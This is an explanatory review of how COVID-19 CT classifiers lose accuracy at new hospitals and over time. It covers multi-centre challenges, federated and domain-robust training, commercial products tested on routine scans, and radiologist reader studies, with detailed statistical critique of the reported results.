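*Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* reports the best external result. Its model was trained on scans from a Wuhan hospital and reached 96 percent accuracy at a hospital in Qianjiang, another city in Hubei. The training data came from only 51 patients with COVID-19 and 55 with "other diseases", who may not all have had pneumonia. The result shows that a network can stay accurate at a nearby hospital, but it is weak evidence of how well the network distinguishes COVID-19 from other pneumonias.

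*Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* (Topff, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2023) describes how independent researchers tested, at five hospitals, a system from the European consortium ICOVAI. The system outlines the diseased lung, then predicts a grade on CO-RADS, the five-step scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of COVID-19. Agreement with radiologists, measured by a kappa that penalises larger differences in grade more heavily, was 0.78 in the internal test and 0.62 in the external one.

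Much of the agreement lost in the external test was on scans that radiologists had graded 1, meaning the lungs looked normal. In the internal test, the system also gave grade 1 to 29 of 30 such scans. In the external test, it did so for only 94 of 137 and graded another 38 as 2 or 3. The drop is smaller if grades 4 and 5 count as positive and the rest as negative. Agreement then fell from 88 to 83 percent on positive scans and from 98 to 92 percent on negative scans, so a hospital that acts only on grades 4 and 5 would notice less of the change. The internal percentages are uncertain because that test had only 72 scans.

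The system also outlined diseased lung less accurately on the external scans, with the Dice score falling from 0.76 to 0.59. Topff and colleagues found that it often missed faint ground glass and marked harmless density at the back of the lungs, where gravity compresses the tissue. It gave grade 1 to a patient with small but typical patches near the lung surface, who later tested positive. Another patient, with poorly inflated lungs and a bacterial-looking pneumonia in one lobe, got grade 5. Different radiologists had labelled the internal and external scans, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the radiologists. The internal kappa was also somewhat inflated, because the developers had removed scans on which every reader gave a different grade.

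### Later patients and new variants

A network can also lose accuracy at its own hospital as patients, treatments and the virus change. The clearest study of this used chest X-rays rather than CT. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, investigated a network whose AUC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same Chicago hospital. The first group's images ended in February 2021 and the second's in January 2022, though the two periods overlapped for a long time. Differences in imaging date, vaccination, severity, equipment, age and sex did not explain the drop.

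The team then retrained the network 200 times on random resamples of the original training patients. On the original test set, the average AUC was 0.71 and the highest was 0.73, so the first result of 0.76 looks lucky. On the second group, the average was 0.66, almost the same as before. About half the apparent decline may therefore be due to chance, which developers can't distinguish from a real decline if they train once and report one split. Each resample contained only about 63 percent of the distinct patients, which could have lowered the scores, but the stable result on the second group suggests that this effect was small. A gap of about 0.05 remained, and Shenouda and colleagues could not trace it to any property of the patients or images.

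The largest CT collections come from the first wave. Grand Challenge's *STOIC2021*, an online competition, used scans of 10,735 people in France with suspected COVID-19, all from March and April 2020. Teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it on scans the teams never saw, so the teams could not tune their networks to the test patients. This is a good way to run a test, but the task was to predict who would need a breathing tube or die within a month. A network can do that by measuring how much of the lung is diseased, without being able to tell COVID-19 from influenza. The results therefore don't show how well networks do at the harder task of telling COVID-19 from other pneumonias, and the patients fell ill before vaccines or the Delta and Omicron variants.

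The scans in the other dated tests also predate Omicron. The European initiative's scans end in July 2020, ICOVAI's external scans in May 2020 and Nguyen's Texas scans in November 2020, so none of these tests can show how a classifier from that period handles the variant.

Changes in the disease give a rough idea of how much sensitivity a classifier might lose. Among patients with disease of similar severity, 57 percent of those with Delta and 32 percent of those with Omicron had a scan typical of COVID-19. If a network detected 90 percent of typical cases and 50 percent of the rest, its sensitivity would be 73 percent for Delta and 63 percent for Omicron, even with the same scanner, hospital and severity of illness. A lower cut-off would catch some of the missed cases, but it would also cause more false alarms, because disease that follows the airways looks more like other pneumonias. Only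 training on newer scans could restore the network's ability to rank COVID-19 above other pneumonias, provided the two still look different enough.

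## Attempts to make a classifier work across hospitals

Developers have tried several ways to keep a classifier accurate at other hospitals. Some train on scans from many hospitals or make the scans more alike before training. Others use the hospital's identity during training, or adjust a trained network to a new hospital's scans. Competitions in 2021, 2025 and 2026 tested many of these methods on shared sets of scans, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate papers.

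### Pooling and federated training

The simplest approach is to pool scans from several hospitals in one training set. The usual loss is an average over all scans, which gives the largest hospital the most influence. Suppose hospital A supplies 900 scans with an average loss of 0.1, and hospital B supplies 100 scans with an average loss of 1.0. The pooled loss is 0.19, and hospital B accounts for about half of it. Kollias, Arsenos and Kollias (2025), in *PHAROS-AFE-AIMI*, trained a network with equal weight for each hospital:

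L = (1/S) × Σ Lₛ

Here S is the number of hospitals and Lₛ is the average loss at hospital s. In the example, the equally weighted loss is 0.55, and hospital B accounts for 91 percent of it, so training puts much more emphasis on reducing errors there. But equal weights don't remove a link between hospital and diagnosis, and Nguyen's networks did no better than chance on datasets left out of training, even after training on several others.

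Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their scans. In federated training, a central server sends the same network to every hospital, and each hospital trains its copy on its own scans. The hospitals return only the adjusted weights. The server averages them and sends the result out for another round. In the standard version, the average is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ are the weights from hospital k, which has nₖ of the n training scans.

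In *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, Dou, So and colleagues (2021) used federated learning to train a network on 60 patients from three Hong Kong hospitals. The network draws boxes around ground glass and consolidation. On 35 patients from Munich, it found 73 percent of the lesions at a setting that allowed one false box per ten slices. A network trained only at the largest Hong Kong hospital found 67 percent. Combining the predictions of three separately trained networks gave 70 percent, so about half of the gain did not require federated training.

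The largest hospital supplied 53 of the 60 training patients, and the other two supplied only seven. The different scanners at those two hospitals may have helped more than the extra patients did. The federated network also did better than one trained on the pooled scans, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.93 on patients from the Hong Kong hospitals. Pooled training uses the same scans with fewer restrictions, so it should do at least as well. That test had only 15 patients, so chance may explain the difference.

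Every patient in the study had COVID-19, so the results show that hospitals can train a lesion detector without sharing scans, but not that the detector can distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Federated training may be harder for that task. If one hospital has only COVID-19 patients, training on its scans can reduce the loss by raising the COVID-19 score of every scan, and averaging the hospitals' networks passes some of that bias to the shared network.

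### The 2021 SPGC-COVID challenge

The SPGC-COVID challenge, part of a 2021 signal-processing conference, asked teams to classify scans as COVID-19, community-acquired pneumonia (CAP) or normal. Khademi and colleagues, who organised it, supplied training scans of 171 patients with COVID-19, 60 with CAP and 76 with normal lungs. These scans were all taken at a standard radiation dose on one scanner at one imaging centre in Tehran.

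The 130 test patients were more varied. One group had low-dose or ultra-low-dose scans from the training centre. A second came from the Tehran Heart Center, which had supplied no training scans, and included some patients with heart disease or previous heart surgery. A third was scanned with the same scanner and settings as the training patients, and a fourth mixed new scans from both centres. The teams received the test images without the diagnoses.

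The six best entries classified 80 to 90 percent of the patients correctly. Their sensitivity for COVID-19 ranged only from 84 to 90 percent, but their sensitivity for CAP ranged from 36 to 89 percent. The entry with the lowest CAP sensitivity recognised none of the ten CAP patients in the Heart Center group, although it correctly classified all ten COVID-19 patients and all ten normal patients there. Even with so few patients, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its CAP sensitivity at that centre is only 31 percent.

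Adding up the results of all six entries gives a better idea of what the change of centre did.

| Test group | COVID-19 correct | CAP correct | Normal correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training centre, low dose | 84% | No patients | 97% |
| Heart Center | 88% | 67% | 80% |
| Training centre, same settings | 90% | 75% | 97% |
| Mixture of both centres | 88% | 77% | 93% |

The fall in CAP sensitivity at the Heart Center came entirely from the entry that found none of the ten cases. The other five together recognised 80 percent of CAP patients there and 76 percent in the group with familiar settings, where one of them recognised only two of ten. CAP was therefore difficult to recognise even without a change of hospital, perhaps because the training set contained so few cases. The change of hospital had a clearer effect on the classification of normal patients, whom the entries more often labelled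 as infected at the Heart Center. Heart disease can cause fluid and other changes in the lungs, which may explain these errors.

The diagnoses were partly based on the scans, which favours networks that recognise the typical pattern. At the training centre, three radiologists based the diagnosis on imaging findings, symptoms, exposure and, if available, an RT-PCR result. At the Heart Center, 13 of the 18 COVID-19 patients had a positive RT-PCR, and a radiologist diagnosed the other five using the same criteria.

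### Retraining on confident predictions

Khademi and colleagues also built their own classifier, which was 93.85 percent accurate before any adaptation. They then tried to improve it with test scans, but without using the diagnoses. Their classifier picks out slices with signs of infection and assigns each one a diagnosis. The adaptation worked as follows:

1. The classifier processed the scans in one test group. If more than 80 percent of a scan's infected slices received the same diagnosis, the team treated the prediction as confident.
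2. From those scans, the team kept the slices whose own scores were also high, and used the predicted diagnoses as labels.
3. The team added these slices to the original training data and retrained the part of the classifier that chooses the diagnosis.
4. The team repeated this for each of the first three test groups, which produced three adapted versions, and averaged their predictions. For each of these groups, the average left out the version adapted to that same group.

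Accuracy rose to 96.15 percent, or 125 of 130 patients instead of 122. McNemar's test, which considers only the patients whom one version gets right and the other gets wrong, shows how little can be concluded from three patients. If the two versions were equally good, each of these patients would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability that all three favour the same version is

p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

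so a result this lopsided would occur a quarter of the time by chance. Six patients, all favouring the same version, would have been enough to bring p below the usual limit of 0.05. The confidence interval for the adapted classifier's accuracy runs from 91 to 99 percent and easily includes the original 94 percent.

The three corrected patients also provide little evidence about adaptation to a new hospital. One was a CAP patient in the Heart Center group. Because of the rule in the fourth step, the versions that corrected this error had been adapted only to scans from the training centre. The version adapted to the Heart Center scans still missed two of the ten COVID-19 patients and two of the ten CAP patients in that group, as before. In the mixed group, which the team had kept out of the retraining, the number of correct answers rose from 38 to 39 of 40.

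Retraining a classifier on its own predictions can strengthen its errors. If a network confidently mistakes CAP for COVID-19 at a new hospital, those scans enter the training set with the wrong label. Another team had already tried a similar method on the same data, feeding in each test group a quarter at a time and updating the network on predictions with a probability of at least 0.9. The updated network reached 72 percent accuracy on the first three groups and recognised only three of the ten COVID-19 patients in the Heart Center group. Khademi and colleagues blame poor training and design. That is possible, since the paper has no score for that network before the updates.

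A hospital could check for this problem by having doctors confirm the diagnoses of a few dozen of its own patients before and after retraining. This takes far less work than labelling a new training set.

### The multi-source challenges and macro-F1

The Multi-Source COVID-19 Detection Challenge ran in 2025 and 2026 with scans from four hospitals, numbered 0 to 3. Kollias and colleagues, who organised it, describe a database of 3,020 scans, 1,035 of them from patients with COVID-19. Teams received 1,224 labelled scans for training and 308 for validation. The organisers withheld the diagnoses for the other 1,488, which they used as the test set. The 2026 edition appears to have reused the 2025 data, because the scan counts are the same in both years.

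The score is based on F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. For COVID-19 it is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of COVID-19 scans that the network recognises, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding figure for scans without COVID-19. In the invented table of 200 patients near the start of this report, F1 is 0.79 for COVID-19 and 0.83 for other pneumonia, so macro-F1 is 0.81. The challenge calculates macro-F1 separately for each hospital and averages the four results, so a network can't hide poor performance at one hospital behind good performance at the others.

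The formula causes trouble when a hospital has few COVID-19 scans. According to *A Heterogeneous Ensemble for Multi-Center COVID-19 Classification from Chest CT Scans* (2026), hospital 2 has 39 in the training set and none in the validation set. With no cases to find, F1 for COVID-19 counts as zero, and even a perfect network has a macro-F1 of 0.5 there. The highest possible validation score is therefore

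(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.875

Any validation figure above 87.5 percent must come from a different formula or different scans.

### Standardising the input

Scans from the four hospitals differ greatly in length, averaging 56 slices at hospital 1 and 289 at hospital 2 (calculated from the counts in Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2025, *Multi Source COVID-19 Detection via Kernel-Density-based Slice Sampling*). In *Taming Domain Shift in Multi-source CT-Scan Classification via Input-Space Standardization* (2025), the same team studied how to remove such differences before training.

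Their program first filters out noise and uses a brightness threshold to find the lungs. It crops the images to the smallest box that contains the lungs on every slice and resizes them, which removes differences in how much of the body each scan shows. The program then measures the area of lung on each slice, fits a smooth curve to these measurements and divides the area under the curve into eight equal shares. It picks one slice from each share, so the network receives the same number of slices from similar parts of the lungs whatever the length of the scan.

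Without cropping or slice selection, EfficientNet, a convolutional network, had an F1 of 70.7 percent. Cropping raised it to 80.5 percent, and adding slice selection raised it to 94.7 percent. A Transformer improved by almost the same amount, from 68.5 to 93.3 percent, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the type of network. Lee and colleagues conclude that slice selection matters most, but their table has no F1 for slice selection without cropping, so it doesn't show how much each step contributes by itself.

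They also measured the distance between the four hospitals' scans in the network's feature space, and reported that standardisation reduced it by 75 percent. That figure compares the full method with cropping alone, which had more than tripled the distance for COVID-19 scans. Compared with no standardisation, the full method reduced the distance by 18 percent for COVID-19 scans and 62 percent for the others.

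Eight slices may also miss early disease, because a patch of haze 15 mm tall in lungs 300 mm tall has about a 40 percent chance of appearing on at least one of them.

### Training the network to ignore or identify the hospital

Another group of methods changes the training loss. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises a network for doing better at some hospitals than at others:

L = mean(Lₛ) + λ × variance(Lₛ)

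If the losses at four hospitals are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.30 and the variance is 0.03. With λ = 1, the mean plus the variance penalty is 0.33. A network with a loss of 0.32 at every hospital has a lower total, although its mean loss is higher. The penalty is used in the hope that a sign which works equally well at all the training hospitals will also work elsewhere. But if one hospital has patients who are harder to classify or more labelling errors, the penalty can make the network worse at the other hospitals without improving it at that one.

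Yang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Halfway to 3D*, used VREx for the first stage of training a three-dimensional network. They combined this network with a second one, trained without VREx, that processes slices in three directions. On the hidden test, the three-dimensional network scored 69.9 percent, the slice network 74.1 percent and the combination 75.1 percent. These results don't show whether VREx helped, because they did not also train the three-dimensional network without it.

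Pritha, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Source Covid-19 Detection in CT Images*, gave their network a second task, identifying the hospital. The loss was

L = L(COVID-19) + γ × L(hospital)

where γ sets the weight of the second task. They argue that this pushes the network towards features that work at every hospital. The loss rewards the opposite, because the network can identify the hospital only if its features contain information about it. Domain-adversarial training, an older method, uses a minus sign for the part of the network that extracts features, so that it learns to make the hospital harder to identify.

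The results are weak too. Without the second task, the network's validation score was 80.1 percent. The team tried four values of γ with the ordinary loss, and every score was lower. They then tried the same values with a loss that corrects for one hospital having fewer scans. Three scores were again lower, and one was higher, at 81.9 percent. That version classified five more of the 308 scans correctly than the original. Picking the best of eight attempts on the same scans used to compare them could easily produce a gain of that size. At the hospital without COVID-19 cases, the scores imply that false alarms rose from four to seven among 45 scans.

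Bai, Lu and colleagues explicitly used the hospital's identity to choose which of their networks should classify a scan. Their three-dimensional network had a macro-F1 of 97.1 percent on validation data, the highest among these entries. But their validation set included 39 training scans, which were its only COVID-19 cases from hospital 2. Without them, the score for hospital 2 could be at most 50 percent, and the average over the four hospitals at most 85.5 percent.

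### Validation scores and hidden-test results

The table makes the entries as comparable as possible. The middle column shows macro-F1 averaged over the four hospitals, as in the challenge.

| Entry | Highest validation F1 reported | Validation, averaged by hospital | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 94.7% | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 94.3% | 83.2% | 75.1% |
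| Pritha and colleagues, 2026 | 91.0% | 81.9% | Not reported |
| Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026 | 97.1% | At most 85.5% | Not reported |

Most of the apparent drop from 94.7 to 77.6 percent for Lee and colleagues comes from the change of formula. This breakdown is approximate because, in their other paper, they attribute the hospital scores to networks each trained on one hospital's data, whereas their hidden-test entry combined two networks. Yang and colleagues report both 94.3 and 83.2 percent as the macro-F1 of the same combined network, but only the lower figure matches their scores by hospital.

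Lee's team tied for first place in 2025 with a team called FDVTS, and the organisers' network scored 70.1 percent. PHAROS AI Factory, the EU-funded centre behind the competition, lists FDVTS as the 2026 winner and Yang's team as runner-up. Yang's team scored lower than the 2025 winners, so these figures show little sign of progress between the two editions.

| Hidden-test macro-F1 | Hospital 0 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
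|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 94.2% | 74.2% | 51.2% | 90.9% |
| FDVTS, 2025 | 96.2% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 92.1% |
| Organisers' network, 2025 | 85.8% | 65.3% | 44.2% | 85.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 91.4% | 71.2% | 49.5% | 88.3% |

A network scores near 50 percent at hospital 2 if it classifies nearly all the scans without COVID-19 correctly but finds almost none of the cases, so these scores do not mean that the networks were guessing. Lee's score is slightly above 50 percent, which is possible only if the hidden test contains at least one COVID-19 scan from that hospital and Lee's network found it. If there are only a few such scans, a quarter of the total score depends heavily on them.

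The results at hospital 1 are more worrying, because scores fell even though the hospital had supplied 340 training scans. Lee and colleagues' score dropped from 88 percent in validation to 74 percent in the hidden test, and Yang and colleagues' from 94 to 71 percent. Part of the drop may come from the mix of patients. COVID-19 scans make up 42 percent of the validation set but only 23 percent of the hidden test, and F1 falls when cases are rarer. A network with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity has a macro-F1 of 0.90 if half the patients have COVID-19, and 0.86 if a fifth do. The organisers have not published the mix at each hospital, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from this difference.

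### Unknown hospitals and other pneumonias

The hidden test is a fair check against tuning a network to the validation scans, but it is not an external test. According to PHAROS AI Factory's rules, the test scans come from the same four hospitals as the training scans, so a network can benefit from learning each hospital's peculiarities. Bai, Lu and colleagues' system is designed to do this. At a fifth hospital, it would have to assign every scan to one of the four hospitals it was trained on, and might choose the wrong networks.

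The organisers could test transfer to a new hospital with the scans they already have. A team would train on three hospitals and test on the fourth, repeating this until each hospital had been left out once. It would have to choose settings such as the cut-off and the value of γ using only the three training hospitals. The 2024 edition of the competition did include a separate challenge on adapting networks to a different source, described in *Domain Adaptation Explainability Fairness in AI for Medical Image* (Kollias, 2024).

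The labels are also a problem. Kollias and colleagues describe the non-COVID-19 group as a mixture of healthy people and patients with other lung conditions, but don't say how many have pneumonia. If a hospital had 100 scans with COVID-19 and 100 without, and ten of those without showed another pneumonia, a network that called every pneumonia COVID-19 but made no other errors would have a macro-F1 of 95 percent. The challenge scores therefore don't show whether a network can distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias.

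SPGC-COVID included both patients with community-acquired pneumonia and scans from a centre not represented in the training data, the Heart Center. But at most 18 of the patients with community-acquired pneumonia came from that centre. Even with 18, a sensitivity of 90 percent would have a confidence interval of about 76 to 100 percent.

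## Use on routine scans and alongside radiologists

A classifier that works well at a new hospital can still produce mostly false alarms there if few of the patients have COVID-19. *Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT* (Jungmann, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports that 19 to 77 percent of patients in earlier external tests had the disease. The share is usually much lower among all hospital patients who have a chest CT.

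### Prevalence and false alarms

If p is the prevalence, the share of scanned patients who have COVID-19, then

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In COVNet's original test, sensitivity was 90 percent, specificity was 96 percent and 29 percent of the scans showed COVID-19. The positive predictive value was therefore

0.90 × 0.29 / (0.90 × 0.29 + 0.04 × 0.71) = 0.90

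At a prevalence of 10 percent the same calculation gives 71 percent, and at 2 percent it gives 31 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients. The last column uses the 68 percent sensitivity and 86 percent specificity that COVNet had in the 2025 three-network comparison, where every patient had pneumonia.

| Prevalence | Correct positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Same, at 68% and 86% |
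|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 261 | 28 | 90% | 66% |
| 10% | 90 | 36 | 71% | 35% |
| 2% | 18 | 39 | 31% | 9% |

As prevalence falls, a negative result is more likely to be correct but adds less information. At 2 percent prevalence, 99.8 percent of COVNet's negative results would be correct, but 98 percent of the patients scanned would not have COVID-19 in the first place.

Radiologists also produce many false positives when they read CT scans for COVID-19. Jungmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which CT had a pooled sensitivity of 94 percent but a positive predictive value of 1.5 to 30.7 percent.

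### Four commercial products on 500 German scans

Jungmann's team tested commercial software on a set of scans closer to a hospital's normal mix. They collected 500 chest CTs from university hospitals in Mainz and Cologne, 50 of them from patients with RT-PCR-confirmed COVID-19. The other 450 dated from 2018. The team picked 400 of these at random from all chest CTs and added 50 known to show ground-glass opacity. Nearly half of the 450 showed no lung disease, and 102 showed ground glass.

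The researchers approached nine companies between June 2020 and February 2021, and four took part: contextflow, icometrix, Infervision and Siemens. Each company ran its own software without knowing how many scans showed COVID-19, and returned a yes or no for each scan. The researchers had no agreement to publish results under the companies' names, so they identified the products by number. Two radiologists with 7 and 10 years of experience read the same scans without clinical information.

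| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity, all scans | Specificity, no ground glass | Specificity, ground glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 96% | 62% | 76% | 15% |
| Product 2 | 77% | 31% | 27% | 39% |
| Product 3 | 62% | 80% | 90% | 46% |
| Product 4 | 85% | 60% | 62% | 53% |
| Radiologist 1 | 92% | 88% | 98% | 52% |
| Radiologist 2 | 79% | 92% | 99% | 67% |

The figures for scans without ground glass come from subtracting the paper's counts for scans with ground glass from its counts for all scans. The sensitivities leave out two COVID-19 patients whose scans looked normal.

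Product 4 was almost as good as Radiologist 1 on the scans with ground glass. It identified 41 of the 48 COVID-19 patients and correctly ruled out the disease in 54 of the 102 others, compared with 44 and 53 for the radiologist. It did much worse on the 348 comparison scans without ground glass, which should have been easy, raising 132 false alarms while the two radiologists raised 7 and 4. Many routine scans show tumours, effusions or congested vessels, and a network trained mostly on pneumonia and healthy lungs might misclassify them. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers had no information about the companies' training data at the time.

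The reported AUCs ran from 0.54 to 0.79 on all scans and from 0.54 to 0.69 on those with ground glass. They look terrible beside the developers' figures above 0.9, but the comparison is unfair. Because the companies returned only a yes or no, each of these AUCs is simply the average of sensitivity and specificity. For Product 1, that is (0.96 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.79. If the underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, a rough estimate of the full AUC is

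AUC ≈ Φ((Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity)) / √2)

This gives about 0.92 for Product 1 on all scans and 0.69 on those with ground glass. The product may have ranked the full mix of patients quite well, but by either measure it did poorly on the harder task of classifying scans with ground glass.

A positive result from Product 1 told a doctor very little about a patient with ground glass. The product processed 149 such scans, 48 of them (32 percent) from patients with COVID-19. It called 132 positive, and 46 of those were correct. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was

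0.958 / 0.851 = 1.13

so a positive result raised the probability of COVID-19 from 32 to 35 percent. A positive result from Product 4 raised it to 46 percent, and one from the radiologists to 47 or 53 percent. A negative result from Product 1 was more informative, lowering the probability to 12 percent, but only 17 of the 149 patients got one.

Jungmann and colleagues emphasise the products' high negative predictive values, which ranged from 82 to 99 percent. Calling every scan negative would have been correct for 90 percent of the patients in the full set. The 82 percent is for Product 2, which analysed only 174 scans because it could not process those made with contrast dye. COVID-19 patients were much less likely than others to have received the dye, so 22 percent of the scans it analysed showed COVID-19. Its positive predictive value was 24 percent, only slightly higher than that share.

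The products also disagreed with one another. On the scans with ground glass, kappa was 0.37 between Products 1 and 3 and 0.28 between Products 1 and 4. For the other four pairs it was between −0.14 and 0.09, about what chance would produce. A patient's result would have depended heavily on which product the hospital had bought.

These were early versions, and later ones may have been better. The sensitivities are also imprecise because they are based on 48 COVID-19 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 86 to 99 percent for Product 1 and 49 to 76 percent for Product 3. The false-alarm rates are based on many more scans, except for Product 2.

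### Software as an alert

The researchers suggest that improved software could flag a suspicious scan as soon as it is finished, and the patient would then have an RT-PCR test. This could help in hospitals that don't test everyone, especially when the doctor ordered the CT for another reason.

Product 1, which had the highest sensitivity, would have somewhat better specificity on purely routine scans, because the team had added 50 scans with ground glass to the comparison group. Without them, about 13 percent of the comparison scans would show ground glass, and specificity would be about 68 percent. If a hospital performed 1,000 scans and 20 of the patients had COVID-19, the software would correctly flag 19 of those patients and raise about 317 false alarms.

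An extra swab costs little, so a hospital might accept this if an alert led only to a test. It would not be worthwhile if staff isolated every flagged patient until the result arrived. At the study's rates, Radiologist 1 would find 18 of the 20 patients and raise about 78 false alarms. A radiologist reads the scan anyway, so the main benefit the software could offer is an earlier warning.

### A later test in Ulm

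A 2023 study at Ulm University Hospital tested a Siemens prototype on 144 patients: 52 with COVID-19, 24 with bacterial pneumonia, 25 with fungal pneumonia and 43 without pneumonia. *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis* reports a sensitivity of 81 percent and a specificity of 50 percent. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off of 63 percent on the same scans. The radiologist had the same sensitivity and a reported specificity of 97 percent. The researchers seem to have calculated that specificity by dividing the radiologist's four false alarms by all 144 patients. Dividing by the 92 without COVID-19 gives 96 percent.

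As in Jungmann's test, the software had trouble with patients who should have been easy to classify. It correctly ruled out COVID-19 in only 16 of the 43 patients without pneumonia (37 percent), compared with 30 of the 49 with other pneumonias (61 percent). The average COVID-19 probability it assigned was 0.66 for patients without pneumonia and 0.80 for those with COVID-19.

The study refers readers to Mortani Barbosa and colleagues for a detailed account of the classifier. In their 16-institution test, the network correctly classified 32 of 34 scans without disease as negative. The Ulm team ran a later prototype on different scanners and did not explain why it flagged so many unaffected lungs. A hospital that relied on the published specificity would have expected fewer false positives than the Ulm team found.

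The prototype didn't save time either. It also outlines and measures the diseased areas, but staff had to correct the outlines in every patient, and 45 percent needed major corrections. Processing took an average of 7.6 minutes per scan.

### What became of the products

The icometrix product, icolung, reached hospitals early. imec (2020), a Belgian research institute that helped develop it, announced in April 2020 that icolung had received a CE mark, which allows clinical use in Europe. In *Regulatory information*, NICE, the body that assesses health technologies in England, lists icolung as a class I device, the lowest European risk class. However, Jungmann and colleagues say all four products were under development and not for sale when they first tested them. The two accounts may refer to different functions. The announcement describes icolung as measuring lung damage in patients already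 admitted with COVID-19, whereas the German researchers tested whether the products could identify patients who had COVID-19.

According to King's College London, more than 75 hospitals used icolung, it had analysed over 35,000 scans, and a free roll-out to 800 European hospitals was under way. The European Union helped pay for this through a project called icovid, which King's researchers joined. CORDIS's *AI-based chest CT analysis enabling rapid COVID diagnosis and prognosis*, the project's report to February 2023, describes the software's purpose as supporting both diagnosis and prognosis.

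InferVision's product was also in use. The European Commission's *Using AI to fast and effectively diagnose COVID-19 in hospitals* announced funding for a CT tool in ten hospitals and promised a diagnosis in less than a minute. InferVision stated in 2021 that this was its software and that hospitals in nine countries had reported strong benefits. The company's product description mentions comparing scans over time and measuring changes, which is a different task from distinguishing COVID-19 from influenza. Siemens's software was still a prototype in the Ulm study.

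Academic developers also released tools. The European initiative behind *A deep learning based application for COVID 19 diagnosis on CT* put its classifier on a free research website, where more than 300 users ran over 7,000 analyses. More than ten institutions installed it locally to analyse eligible scans automatically. Its developers wrote in 2023 that its effect on radiologists' accuracy and efficiency still needed study. The ICOVAI consortium also intended its system for clinical use, but Topff and colleagues concluded that the drop in agreement with radiologists at other hospitals limited its potential for such use.

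Counts of users and scans show that hospitals were willing to try the software, but not how often it was right or whether it changed doctors' decisions.

### Radiologists reading with AI

A classifier that does no better than a radiologist may still help one if the two make different mistakes. Testing this requires showing radiologists the classifier's answers, and few early studies did so. Kriza, Amenta and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, reviewed 12 studies that compared AI with human readers on chest X-rays or CT. In nine, the readers and the AI read the images separately. Only three also gave readers the AI's answers.

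One of the three had only 18 test patients. Another, *Using artificial intelligence to assist radiologists in distinguishing COVID-19*, used 694 cases, 118 of them with COVID-19. Its reference diagnosis was the hospital's final decision, which relied partly on radiologists' readings, so the software could be marked wrong for contradicting a radiologist's mistake. Kriza and colleagues found that AI or AI-supported reading generally did at least as well as unaided readers. They considered the studies too varied to pool and concluded only that AI may add value.

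In the third and best-known study, *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on scans of patients with COVID-19 or another pneumonia. Six radiologists with 10 to 20 years of chest CT experience then classified 119 test scans, first unaided and later with the network's probability estimates.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
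|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 88% | 95% |
| Specificity | 88% | 91% | 96% |

False positives and false negatives both became less common, so the radiologists did more than shift their cut-off. They would have been even more accurate if they had accepted the network's answer every time, but a radiologist can't know in advance that the software is right 96 percent of the time, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be that accurate elsewhere.

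Most of the COVID-19 scans came from China and most of the other pneumonia scans from the United States, so source confounding may have made the network's advice better in this test than it would be in a hospital. In a separate test at other hospitals, the network's accuracy was 87 percent, close to the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the original test scans. In that test too, all the COVID-19 patients came from one hospital in Hunan and all the others from one in Pennsylvania.

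The radiologists also knew each patient's age, which was a clue because the COVID-19 patients averaged 48 years old and the others 62. They always read the scans without AI first and then with it, perhaps only a day later in some cases, because the study did not require a longer gap. They received no feedback in between, but some may have remembered a difficult scan and reconsidered it. A fairer design would have half the readers start with AI and the other half without it.

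### A small gain in accuracy and a loss of sensitivity

*AI support for accurate and fast radiological diagnosis of COVID-19* (Meng, Kottlors and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger reader study with a version of COVNet. This study and the 2025 three-network comparison use the same 1,591 scans, so their similar results for COVNet do not independently confirm each other.

Four Chinese and four German radiologists read 180 of the test scans, half from patients with COVID-19 and half from patients with other pneumonias. Half of the radiologists had less than five years of training. They read the scans without AI in May 2021 and again in September, in a different order, with COVNet's answer displayed before they decided. Each round produced 1,440 decisions.

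| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity | 79.0% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Specificity | 79.2% | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| Average time per scan | 36 seconds | 27 seconds | – |
| Agreement between readers (kappa) | 0.34 | 0.58 | – |

The abstract reports the higher accuracy and specificity but omits the fall in sensitivity. Across 1,440 decisions, the radiologists raised about 89 fewer false alarms but missed about 55 more COVID-19 cases, so the increase in accuracy amounts to a net gain of 34 correct decisions.

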